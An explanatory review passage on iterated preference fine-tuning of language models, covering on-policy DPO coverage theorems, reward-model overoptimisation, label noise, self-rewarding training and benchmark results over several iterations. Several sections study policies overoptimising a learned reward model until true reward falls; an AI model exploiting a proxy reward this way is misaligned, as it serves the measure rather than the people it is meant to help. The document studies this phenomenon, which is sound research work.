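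With only 1,000 pairs per batch, the first fit depends on about 20 useful comparisons, and one standard error covers probabilities of giving the better response from 1 to 99 per cent. A policy that reaches 99 per cent collects data as poor as the starting policy's, because it almost never gives the worse response. Training on the policy's own responses therefore improves the data it collects next only if the first batch is large enough to prevent this overshoot.

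### The theorem

Kim, Yun and colleagues study linear softmax policies, which reweight the starting policy $\pi_0$ according to a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\exp\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big).$$

The target has weights $\theta^*$. Each iteration samples $n$ pairs from the current policy, obtains labels and minimises the DPO loss on that batch alone, with $\pi_0$ as the reference throughout. The loss is strongly convex in this setting, so the remaining error comes from the limited sample.

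They measure coverage with the covariance matrix of the features, $\mathbb{V}(\pi)$. The coverage number of a policy $\pi$ is the smallest $C$ for which $\mathbb{V}(\pi^*) \preceq C\,\mathbb{V}(\pi)$. This means that the variance under the target is at most $C$ times the variance under the policy in every direction of feature space. A large number means poor coverage. In the two-response example, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the better response, so the coverage number is about 25 at the start and 1.6 when $p$ is 0.19. Let $C(r)$ be the largest coverage number among policies whose weights are within a distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. It is at most $e^{2r}$.

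If the current weights are within $r_k$ of the target, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the next weights are within $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{52\,e^{4\beta R}\,d}{\lambda\beta^2}\;\frac{C(r_k)}{n}\;\ln\frac{9\beta R n}{\delta}.$$

Here $R$ is an upper limit on the length of $\theta^*$, and $\lambda$ is the smallest variance of the features under the target in any direction. The bound holds as long as $r_{k+1}$ is no larger than $R$ or $1/(2\beta)$.

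The proof first shows that, on pairs like those in the batch, the fitted policy's predicted preference probabilities have an average squared error of at most roughly $d/n$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. This makes the weights accurate in directions where the current policy's responses vary. The target's responses may vary mostly in other directions, so extending the bound to them multiplies it by the coverage number.

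A smaller distance guarantees better coverage, which guarantees a smaller distance after the next batch. The table shows the resulting bounds when $C(r) = e^{2r}$, the initial distance is 2, and the factor multiplying $C(r_k)$ is 0.01 for a batch of $N$ pairs. The table ignores the logarithm, which changes slowly.

| Iteration | Own responses, $N$ pairs per batch | Own responses, $N/4$ pairs per batch | Starting policy's responses, $N$ more pairs each time, all pooled |
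|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

With a ninth of $N$, the formula gives 2.2 after one iteration, which is more than the initial distance, so it doesn't guarantee progress. With enough data, the bound shrinks quickly and then levels off at the accuracy that one batch allows.

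In the last column, coverage never improves, so the bound falls only as the inverse square root of the amount of data. Matching four on-policy batches would take about 43 batches. Kim, Yun and colleagues prove that if all pairs come from the starting policy, every method has an error of order $\sqrt{d\,C(R)/n}$ on some problems. The proof uses a starting policy that almost never gives the responses needed to identify the target.

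Training on fixed data of this kind therefore requires about $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. On-policy DPO requires about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\ln(R/\varepsilon)$. Ignoring constants, if $C(R) = 10{,}000$, $R = 9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, fixed data require a million comparisons and on-policy DPO requires about 45,000.

The batch size needed for progress is proportional to $C(r)/r^2$, which is large early on, when coverage is poor, and again near the end, when $r$ is small. Kim, Yun and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more comparisons at the start and end of a run. Wachi and colleagues found much the same pattern in their analysis of automatically checked answers.

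The proof requires strong assumptions. Labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, the policy class must contain the target, and the target's responses must vary in every feature direction. Coverage must also worsen with distance in a regular way, though one can always use the bound $e^{2r}$ instead. The proof also assumes fixed features, whereas fine-tuning changes a network's internal features. If another model supplies the labels, the loop converges towards that model's preferences, whether or not users share them.

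The constants are also far too large for planning a run. Guaranteeing any progress at 95 per cent confidence over five iterations requires about 400 million comparisons per iteration, assuming ten features, $\beta = 0.1$, $R = 2$, the largest possible $\lambda$ and $C(R) = e^{2R}$.

### From a shrinking bound to expected reward

Even with batches that large, the theorem proves only that an upper bound on the policy's distance from the target shrinks at every iteration, not that the policy improves every time. The actual distance can still grow, and this becomes likely once the bound has levelled off. Each iteration fits a new batch and discards the old ones, so the errors late in a run are close to independent draws from the same distribution, and about half of those iterations should move the policy away from the target. Pooling the batches would make these setbacks smaller.

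The distance to the target also isn't a measure of expected reward. For any policy,

$$\Big(J(\pi^*) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)\Big) - \Big(J(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\Big) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

so getting closer to the target in KL divergence always raises the penalised objective, but not necessarily $J$. In the two-response example, the first update might give the better response 81 per cent of the time and the second might give it exactly 50 per cent, as the target does. The second policy is the better solution to the penalised problem, but its expected reward is 0.14 lower. Kim, Yun and colleagues prefer closeness to the target as a goal, because maximising reward alone can hide a collapse onto a single response.

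### Better samples than the policy's own

If coverage is what matters, the policy's own responses aren't necessarily the best data. Kim, Yun and colleagues also analyse a sampler that takes half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen to keep the largest prediction error small. In the two-response example, that distribution gives each response half the time. The first batch of 10,000 then contains about 2,600 useful pairs instead of 198. Two iterations are enough with this sampler, and the required batch size doesn't depend on the starting policy's coverage. But computing the fixed distribution requires solving a separate problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which nobody can do for a language model.

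*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how the sampled responses affect a single gradient step. The step makes a response more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the current policy implies, and less likely if it wins fewer. A response that never appears in the data gets no update, so any error in the probability the policy gives it remains. This analysis treats responses separately, but in a network similar responses share parameters, so updating one can change the others. When the researchers trained on a full dataset instead of a single pair, many of the chosen responses became less likely.

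They also prove that online DPO converges in a model where the policy is a normal distribution and the reward is minus the squared distance from the ideal response. If each iteration resets the reference to the current policy, the error in the policy's mean after $t$ iterations is $\beta/(\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2)$ times its initial value, where $\sigma_0^2$ is the initial variance. With $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma_0^2 = 0.5$, the error falls to a half, a third and a quarter of its initial value after one, two and three iterations. The variance shrinks by the same factor, so expected reward rises every time. But the proof assumes that every iteration finds the exact optimum, and it holds for any sampling distribution that can produce every response. The improvement therefore comes from exact reweighting with a reset reference and doesn't depend on the quality of the samples.

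Sample quality affects how quickly training finds each optimum. Kim, Bai and colleagues propose replacing one response in each pair with the best of $K$ samples. In their model, this makes the loss curve more sharply when the policy's mean is far from the ideal response, which helps optimisation. The curvature near the ideal response is at most three-quarters of what ordinary sampling gives, because the selected responses are too similar. Best-of-$K$ sampling should therefore help most in early iterations.

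They tested the idea on an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, with a reward model choosing the best response. One round with improved responses beat ordinary DPO in 52.7 per cent of comparisons, and a further round beat the first in 52.1 per cent. Only the second comparison is between a policy and its predecessor, and the margin is small. In a test with 1,000 comparisons, chance would typically move a win rate by about 1.6 points. The final policy beat ordinary DPO in 58.6 per cent of comparisons, more than the roughly 55 per cent that a Bradley–Terry model would predict from the other two win rates.

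The optimistic algorithms discussed earlier add bonuses for exploration, but these may be unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that sampling according to the current estimates, with no bonus, keeps total regret on the KL-penalised objective to order $\log T$ over $T$ iterations. This works because the KL penalty keeps every candidate for the best policy within a bounded probability ratio of the reference, so no good response can be too rare. The limit on that ratio is still about 22,000 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$. Like the other regret bounds, this one allows occasional bad iterations.

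### What happened in training

Kim, Yun and colleagues first tried on-policy DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two summaries per post, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model picked the better one, and training ran for five iterations with $\beta = 0.1$. For comparison, they trained the same starting model for five epochs on the pairs from the first iteration. They repeated the experiment five times and had GPT-5 mini compare the trained models' summaries with the starting model's. The on-policy models improved strongly in both win rate and reward score, while the comparison models levelled off early and got worse after the first epoch.

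The coverage account predicts this result, but the comparison doesn't isolate coverage. The on-policy run trained on five batches of new labels, while the other run trained on one batch five times. Training a model on five separate batches from the starting policy would show how much of the difference comes from better responses rather than more of them.

The larger experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and labels from ArmoRM. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 against answers from GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers. The starting model's win rate was 32.0 per cent.

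| Method | Iteration 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy DPO | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Preference distillation, fixed reference | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with calibrated rewards | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

On-policy DPO improved at every iteration, by 7.9, 3.3 and 2.3 points. After one iteration it was behind three epochs of DPO on fixed data, which reached 41.3, but after two it was ahead. Preference distillation, which trains on the reward model's estimated win probabilities instead of a single label per pair, also improved each time. Over the same iterations, its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 77.6 to 77.3 and then 77.0 per cent, but stayed above the starting model's 75.9.

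Three rising scores for one model don't show that every iteration helps. In the *TPMM-DPO* (2026) experiments, ordinary iterative DPO peaked at 28.7 per cent in its second iteration and dropped to 23.4 per cent in the third.

The policy trained with REBEL improved for three iterations and then declined. REBEL uses regression to fit the change in two responses' log-probabilities to the difference in their rewards, with the previous policy as the reference. Kim, Yun and colleagues had predicted the decline because, when the reference is reset at each iteration, exact updates compound and push the policy towards a single response per prompt.

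The timing fits that explanation less well. The KL weight was $10^{-6}$ in the first iteration, $10^{-4}$ in the second and $10^{-2}$ afterwards. If every update were exact, the first three would multiply each response's probability by $\exp(1{,}010{,}100\,\hat r)$, and the last two would add only 200 to the coefficient of $\hat r$, so the collapse would happen in the first iteration. Real training evidently stopped far short of the exact solution. Compounding would also raise the average ArmoRM score, so a lower win rate suggests either training errors or a disagreement between ArmoRM and the AlpacaEval judge. The decline is also only 0.9 points, and without repeated runs we can't tell how much of it is noise.

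The calibrated version subtracts $\beta_c \log(\pi_k/\pi_0)$ from the reward before each update, which reduces the incentive to favour responses that training has already made more likely. Under exact updates, the policy settles at the solution for a single KL weight of $\beta_c$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\beta_c = 0.5$, the coefficient of the reward in the exponent goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approaches 2, while under REBEL it goes 1, 2, 3 and keeps growing. In the experiment, the calibrated version's score rose at all five iterations but finished only 0.3 points above REBEL's best, so stopping REBEL after the third iteration would have worked almost as well.

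On-policy data can also be the wrong choice for a weak starting model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on either their own responses or existing UltraFeedback responses, with PairRM labelling both. One iteration on its own responses raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval win rate from 24.6 to 34.0 per cent, against 27.7 with the existing responses. For the weaker Zephyr model, the existing responses worked better, raising its win rate from 8.1 to 20.8 per cent, against 13.7 with its own responses. Phi-2, weaker still, fell from 5.8 to 4.2 per cent after training on its own responses. A second on-policy iteration raised it only to 5.6, although differences this small could be noise.

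Sun, Li and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. A model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and only later benefits from high-quality responses close to its own. Zephyr's second iteration fits this account. After a first iteration on existing responses, training Zephyr on its own responses raised its win rate by another 12.5 points, while training it on more existing responses added only 3.0.

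These results don't contradict the lower bound of Kim, Yun and colleagues, which applies to fixed data from the starting policy. UltraFeedback's responses come from other models and can include good answers that Zephyr or Phi-2 would almost never write. In the theorem's terms, outside data can have better coverage than the policy's own responses, and a weak model's first batch may fall below the threshold for progress.

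### An earlier prediction of diminishing returns

Four years before the coverage theorem, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, predicted how much repeated retraining of the reward model should help. They trained policies with PPO against learned reward models and scored them with a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model. The gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, following the formula

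$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the initial gain, and $b$ describes how quickly overoptimisation sets in.

Now divide the same distance into $k$ equal parts and train a new reward model for each. If every part follows the formula afresh, the total is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

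The benefit of retraining is therefore $b\,d\log k$. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, the gold reward is 3.1 with one reward model, 5.2 with two, 7.3 with four and 9.3 with eight. Every doubling adds 2.1, so each additional reward model adds less than the one before it, from 2.1 for the second to 0.4 for the eighth.

These diminishing returns come from holding the total distance fixed. Under the formula, every iteration within a single run adds the same reward, since each covers the same distance with the same coefficients. If the total distance were not limited, the highest achievable reward would grow in proportion to $k$ without limit, which can't be right if the true reward has a maximum.

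Gao and colleagues state that the prediction assumes the coefficients stay the same in every iteration and the distances add up. They warn that the result can hold only up to some maximum $k$, because the fitted curve is infinitely steep at zero and breaks down for very short distances. The coverage theorem suggests that the coefficients might improve if each policy collects more informative comparisons, but they could also get worse if the new responses are harder to judge. The formula was a prediction about iterated training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* later tested iterated training with a gold reward.

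### When the policy labels its own data

In self-rewarding training, the policy supplies the labels as well as the responses. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simple form in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy. Each iteration resets the reference to that policy. With exact updates, this gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta},$$

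so likely responses become more likely and the rest fade.

They measure the policy's initial confidence with $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of its most likely response. If that response has ten tokens, each with probability one half, its inverse probability is 1,024. After one iteration with $n$ samples, some problems leave the policy giving its favourite response a probability of at most one half on a share of prompts of order $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$ or more, apart from logarithmic factors and the size of the policy class. For $T$ iterations, they prove an upper bound on the share of prompts where that probability is at most $1-\delta$:

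$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}},$$

again leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any policy in the run, including the initial one, gives its favourite response to any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up.

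The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with more iterations, and Fu and colleagues say this is why self-rewarding overcomes a poor start. But by the definition of $c$, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, so the shrinking term is never larger than the one beside it. Further iterations can therefore cut this bound by at most half, and the bound still depends on the initial policy through $c$.

The bigger limitation is that the theorem only shows the policy becoming confident in its own favourite response, which need not be good. Fu and colleagues write that the early iterations are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". In the three-response example, suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, so the second response is the best, while the initial probabilities are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, each exact update squares the probabilities and renormalises them. The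 first update raises expected reward from 0.30 to 0.36 because it nearly eliminates the worst response. Later updates mostly move probability from the best response to the favourite, so expected reward falls to 0.29 and then 0.14.

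## What do fine-tuning runs over several iterations show?

In theory, a run can improve steadily, level off or get worse, depending on the labels, the size of the updates and the reference policy. In published runs, the first iteration usually brings the largest gain, and gains are often small by the third. A few runs finish below their peak. Benchmark scores correlate only loosely with true reward, so the most informative experiment is one where the true reward is known.

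### Four iterations with a gold reward model

For *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi fine-tuned a policy over four iterations. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the data came from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of everyday instructions. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers, while the learned reward models had only 70 or 160 million. In each iteration, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the labels and trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions, so they could see the true reward rise and fall within an iteration. They used eight random seeds, except for one configuration with four.

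The runs differed in what each iteration reused from earlier ones. The reward model could train on the newest comparisons alone, on all the comparisons so far, or on a fixed-size sample from all of them. PPO could optimise the newest reward model or a combination of all the reward models so far. The policy could start from the original checkpoint, from the previous policy, or from a mixture of the previous starting point and the policy trained from it. The KL penalty measured distance from the iteration's starting policy, so the reference stayed fixed when each iteration restarted from the original checkpoint and was reset when it continued from the previous policy.

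The best results came from pooling all the comparisons and restarting from the original checkpoint. In the first iteration, the gold reward rose and then collapsed, turning negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. The KL weight was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02, which did little to restrain the policy. In later iterations, the gold reward stayed positive even at similar divergences, and the learned reward followed it more closely. The gains became small after the third iteration, and slight overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

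Every iteration restarted from the same checkpoint, so only the comparisons from earlier rounds carried over. The improvement must therefore have come from a better reward model, as expected from the analysis of exact updates with a fixed reference.

Pooling might help because old comparisons cover responses that the latest policy no longer gives, or simply because it provides more data. By the fourth iteration, the pool is four times the size of one batch. The fixed-size sample helps to separate these explanations because it includes old comparisons without increasing the total. It did only slightly better than the newest batch alone, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the amount of data.

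Combining reward models worked less well than pooling. With the 70-million-parameter reward models, neither averaging their scores nor averaging their weights was clearly better than using only the newest model. With the 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores, or optimising the lowest of them, worked almost as well as pooling by the fourth iteration.

Average rewards also did not reflect all of the remaining error. The researchers rescaled the learned and gold rewards to the same mean and variance, then measured the distance between their distributions. In every iteration, this distance grew again once the policy had moved far from its starting point, and it grew fastest in the first. A reward model can therefore be roughly right on average about a policy's responses and still score the highest-scoring ones inaccurately, and those are the responses PPO makes more likely.

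### Continuing from a damaged policy

Whether the policy improved depended on where each iteration started. With the reward model trained on a fixed-size sample, policies that restarted from the original checkpoint improved at each iteration. Policies that continued from the previous iteration's policy overoptimised in the first two iterations and never recovered, and their mean gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

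In the earlier three-response example, too, a policy damaged by one bad score recovered more slowly when the reference moved with it. The researchers add that prolonged training also contributed by making the policy's responses less varied, which left even a better reward model few differences to score.

When training started from a mixture of old and new weights, average gold reward rose steadily, but the worst-affected seeds did not recover, and the average stayed below that of the restarted policies. The researchers suspect that mixing weights might catch up after more iterations, because restarting also throws away useful progress. The results of mixing improved considerably with the larger reward model.

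*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* introduces the comparisons by saying that the final iteration "consistently outperforms previous ones for all algorithms". That conflicts with these results and can't be right for the policies that continued from their predecessor, which the same paper describes as degrading further.

The formula of Gao, Schulman and Hilton predicted diminishing returns from replacing the reward model at intervals along the policy's path. In this experiment, the policies that continued from their predecessor came closest to that procedure, yet they did worst. This doesn't refute the formula, because it divides a given distance into short stretches, whereas 6,000 steps of PPO carried the policy well past the point where the gold reward peaked. The restarted policies did show diminishing returns, but each one started over with a better reward model, and the formula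 doesn't describe that case.

These results are averages over seeds, so a rising average doesn't mean that every seed improved at every iteration. The researchers also compare iterations mainly at equal KL divergence. The models are very small by current standards, although Gao and colleagues had found that policy size did not change the shape of the overoptimisation curve.

### Runs scored by benchmarks

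Experiments with larger models usually rely on benchmarks instead of a gold reward. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) compared four methods over three iterations, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and using a separate part of the prompt set for each iteration. In the single-iteration version, the policy wrote five responses to each prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM picked the best and the worst. Two benchmarks compared the trained policies' answers with those of GPT-4 models: AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, and Arena-Hard, which uses harder questions.

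The table also includes results from *TPMM-DPO*, which starts from Llama-3.2-3B and reports how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred each policy's answers to the initial policy's. The GSM8K scores for Llama-2-70B-chat come from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024).

| Starting model | Method | Measure (%) | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 33.4 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.4 | – |
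| | DPO | Arena-Hard | 23.0 | 31.6 | 37.8 | 38.8 | – |
| | XPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 33.4 | 41.0 | 41.3 | 42.4 | – |
| | XPO | Arena-Hard | 23.0 | 32.6 | 36.3 | 35.7 | – |
| | SimPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 33.4 | 38.9 | 41.2 | 42.0 | – |
| | SimPO | Arena-Hard | 23.0 | 28.7 | 28.9 | 32.6 | – |
| | POWER-DL | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 33.4 | 41.4 | 43.5 | 46.6 | – |
| | POWER-DL | Arena-Hard | 23.0 | 34.4 | 39.8 | 42.1 | – |
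| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO, no labels flipped | Wins over initial policy | 50.0 | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | – |
| | DPO, 10% of labels flipped | Wins over initial policy | 50.0 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | – |
| | DPO with merged reference, 10% flipped | Wins over initial policy | 50.0 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 | – |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | DPO with likelihood term | GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |

On AlpacaEval, ordinary DPO gained 6.6 points in its first iteration, 2.1 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Kim, Yun and colleagues used the same starting model, prompt dataset and labeller, but their third iteration of DPO still gained 2.3 points. When a run levels off therefore depends on training details as well as the method and the model.

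XPO, the method from *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, adds a term to DPO that encourages exploration. Its third iteration raised the AlpacaEval score by 1.1 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 0.6. The drop is small enough to be noise, but a run can appear to improve at every iteration on one benchmark and not on another.

Gains don't always shrink from one iteration to the next. SimPO uses no reference policy and divides each response's log-probability by the response's length. On Arena-Hard, it gained 5.7 points in the first iteration, 0.2 in the second and 3.7 in the third, so stopping the run when progress first stalled would have missed the third gain.

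Training that improves chat can also weaken other skills. In one of their single-iteration experiments, Rashidinejad and Tian used existing responses to train a weaker Llama-3-8B model with SimPO. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 8.0 to 25.4 per cent, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 37.1 to 23.4 per cent. Whether that iteration improved the policy depends on how many of its users ask for help with arithmetic.

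### Chance labels and dynamic ones

POWER-DL had the highest scores at every iteration on both benchmarks. Rashidinejad and Tian designed it to address two kinds of error that arise when the data contain few comparisons of some response. Training may make a bad response common because it won by chance, or suppress a good one because it lost by chance.

They prove that the second error can make a policy worse even if it was already the best available. In a problem with three responses, DPO and several of its relatives have at least about a 10 per cent chance of lowering expected reward by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This can happen even when the KL divergence from the initial policy is small. The proof relies on data that rarely include a response the initial policy often gives. That can easily happen with existing datasets but is unlikely with on-policy data, because responses the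 policy gives often also appear in many comparisons.

Their remedy lets the labels change during training. Each label starts at 1, which means full confidence in the recorded choice, and each update moves it slightly towards the probability that the current policy implies. If the policy gives the chosen response a 50 per cent chance of winning and the label moves a tenth of the way, the label drops to 0.95. The gradient is zero once the label equals the implied probability. A pair of responses that appears often moves the policy towards the recorded preferences before its labels have changed much, while a rarely compared pair loses its influence and the policy's odds for it stay close to their initial value.

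The method also changes the objective, for instance by weighting log-probabilities by response length, so the three-iteration results don't isolate the effect of the changing labels. In the single-iteration experiments with the same starting model and prompts, adding the changing labels raised the AlpacaEval score from 46.9 to 49.0 per cent and the Arena-Hard score from 38.0 to 41.5.

### The same run with more errors in the labels

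Swapped preference labels explain the decline in *TPMM-DPO* more specifically than the number of iterations does. By default, the experiments swap the chosen and rejected responses in a random 10 per cent of pairs, and in this setting the length-adjusted score fell from 28.7 to 23.4 per cent in the third iteration. With no swaps, the same training procedure improved the policy at all three iterations, with scores of 58.2, 62.0 and 63.9 per cent.

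The first iteration trained on existing human comparisons. In later ones, the policy wrote new responses and the reward model UltraRM-13B labelled them, before the random swaps. Each iteration reset the reference to the latest policy. Win rates over the initial policy varied with the share of swapped labels:

| Labels swapped | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
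| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

The results in two rows are as expected. When half of the labels are wrong, they contain no information about quality, and the policy stays near its starting point. When 70 per cent are wrong, training mostly rewards the worse response, and every iteration makes the policy worse.

The results at 10 and 30 per cent are harder to explain. With enough data, random errors at those rates should weaken each update without reversing it, but the third iteration undid part of the second's gain. At 10 per cent, the average UltraRM score also fell, from 0.621 to 0.589, almost back to the initial policy's 0.582. UltraRM also labelled the new responses, so a mismatch between judge and labeller can't explain the fall.

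Fu and Xue, who ran these experiments, think that resetting the reference passes errors from one iteration to the next. Resetting alone can't be the cause, because the run without swaps also reset its reference and kept improving. Their results are consistent with resetting and label errors causing harm together, but a run with swapped labels and a fixed reference would test this more directly.

Their remedy is to set the reference to a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far. They learn the weights from preference pairs and add a term that keeps the average from relying on a single policy. With 10 per cent of the labels swapped, the win rate rose to 68.4 per cent in the third iteration, compared with 63.7 per cent for a plain average. Because the average includes the initial policy, the reference moves away from that policy more slowly than if each iteration replaced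 the reference completely.

Merging also helped when the labels had no errors, raising the third-iteration win rate from 63.9 to 70.8 per cent, so it must do more than protect against bad labels. When half of the labels were swapped, merging made no lasting difference, because no choice of reference can supply information that the labels lack.

### When the comparisons stop teaching

Labels for math problems are easier to obtain and more reliable, because a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. In 2024, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't, and trained on the pairs using the DPO loss plus a term that directly raised the probability of the correct solution, since plain DPO can lower it.

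Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 17.5 points in the first iteration, then by 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5. The gains shrank even though the labels were near-perfect. As a policy improves, more of its solutions to a given problem are correct, and a problem provides no pairs if the policy always solves it or never does.

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, found a similar slowdown and a way to delay it. Over three rounds of DPO on mathematics, their model's average score rose from 62.7 to 65.8. A separate run of six rounds had nearly converged after the third. The researchers then sampled at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable and the solutions more varied, and the model improved again. The early plateau therefore occurred because the model's solutions had become too similar to provide useful comparisons, not because the model had reached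 the limit of what it could learn. This is how the low reward variance that slows exact updates appears in practice.

*Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024), a related method, ran out of training signal for a different reason. It gets its comparisons from a search in which the model explores several lines of reasoning and keeps the most promising steps. Training then teaches the model to prefer those steps, so that it can reason as well without searching. On Bamboogle, a set of multi-step questions, a Llama-2-7B model trained only in this way improved by 4 per cent over two iterations.

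Once the model reasoned about as well without the search as with it, new comparisons from the search no longer identified better reasoning. Further training then made the model worse, while performance levelled off in a variant that began with ordinary supervised training on the reasoning selected by the search.

### Training between deployments

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop that more closely resembles commercial practice, in which a company deploys a policy, records a batch of conversations, retrains the policy on them and deploys it again. The paper's method, IterPO, learns from a numerical outcome, such as the price a seller obtains, rather than from comparisons. It is therefore not preference learning in the strict sense, but it also alternates between fitting a learned reward and optimising the policy.

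The outcome is known only at the end of a conversation, so IterPO first trains a model to predict it from the conversation so far and a candidate reply. GRPO then trains the policy to write replies with high predicted outcomes. If the predictions are exact and the new policy's replies are on average at least as good as the old policy's in every situation, a classical theorem guarantees that the new policy does at least as well overall. Liu and colleagues' theorem uses the same argument.

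Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for four rounds on six negotiation tasks, with three seeds and an unchanged copy of the model as the other party. The predictions came from 400 conversations per round. Each turn reduced the value of an agreement by 10 per cent.

The main results show gains over the initial policy on unseen scenarios in all six tasks, but they come from whichever round did best on the training scenarios. After the fourth round, the scores were the same in five tasks, but in the sixth, a five-issue negotiation between project partners, the score was 0.51 instead of 0.65. The initial policy had scored 0.48, so most of the gain had disappeared.

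Jiang and colleagues point out that the policy reached agreement in more than 95 per cent of these negotiations after the first round, which left less room for improvement. That could explain a plateau, but not a fall this large. They defend reporting the best round by arguing that a company could also keep its best policy. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but it means the main results can't show whether every round helped.

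Some of the methods compared with IterPO fared worse. One baseline used GRPO on each reply separately, without considering the reply's later consequences. On a task in which two parties divide books, hats and balls, its best policy scored 0.58 but its final policy scored only 0.36, below the initial 0.52. Another baseline imitated the policy's own successful conversations and ended at 0.24. It trained only on conversations that ended in agreement, which can include bad deals.

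### Labels from people and from the model itself

Most of these runs use a model or a program as the labeller, but the earliest industrial runs used people. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found that their reward models were unreliable at high scores, where there were few comparisons to train on. They therefore deployed their latest policies to crowdworkers, added the new comparisons to the old, and retrained. Each new policy started from the initial checkpoint, the choice that later worked best with a gold reward model. In a test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the policy whose data included these later rounds.

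Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta produced five successive versions of the chat model in *Llama 2*. The models improved overall, but the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained it only on responses from the second version, and then began to include the best responses from all earlier versions. A single overall score would not have shown this loss, because few prompts ask for rhymes.

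Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on its own judgements for two iterations. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate rose by about five points in each iteration, from 9.9 to 15.4 and then 20.4 per cent. *CREAM* (2024) reports that the gains may diminish after several iterations for smaller models of around 7 billion parameters, and suggests that this happens because errors in the model's judgements accumulate.

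The method in *CREAM* compares how the current model and its predecessor rank the same responses, and relies less on the preferences when the two rankings disagree. This can catch unstable judgements, but not mistakes that both models make, such as preferring long answers.

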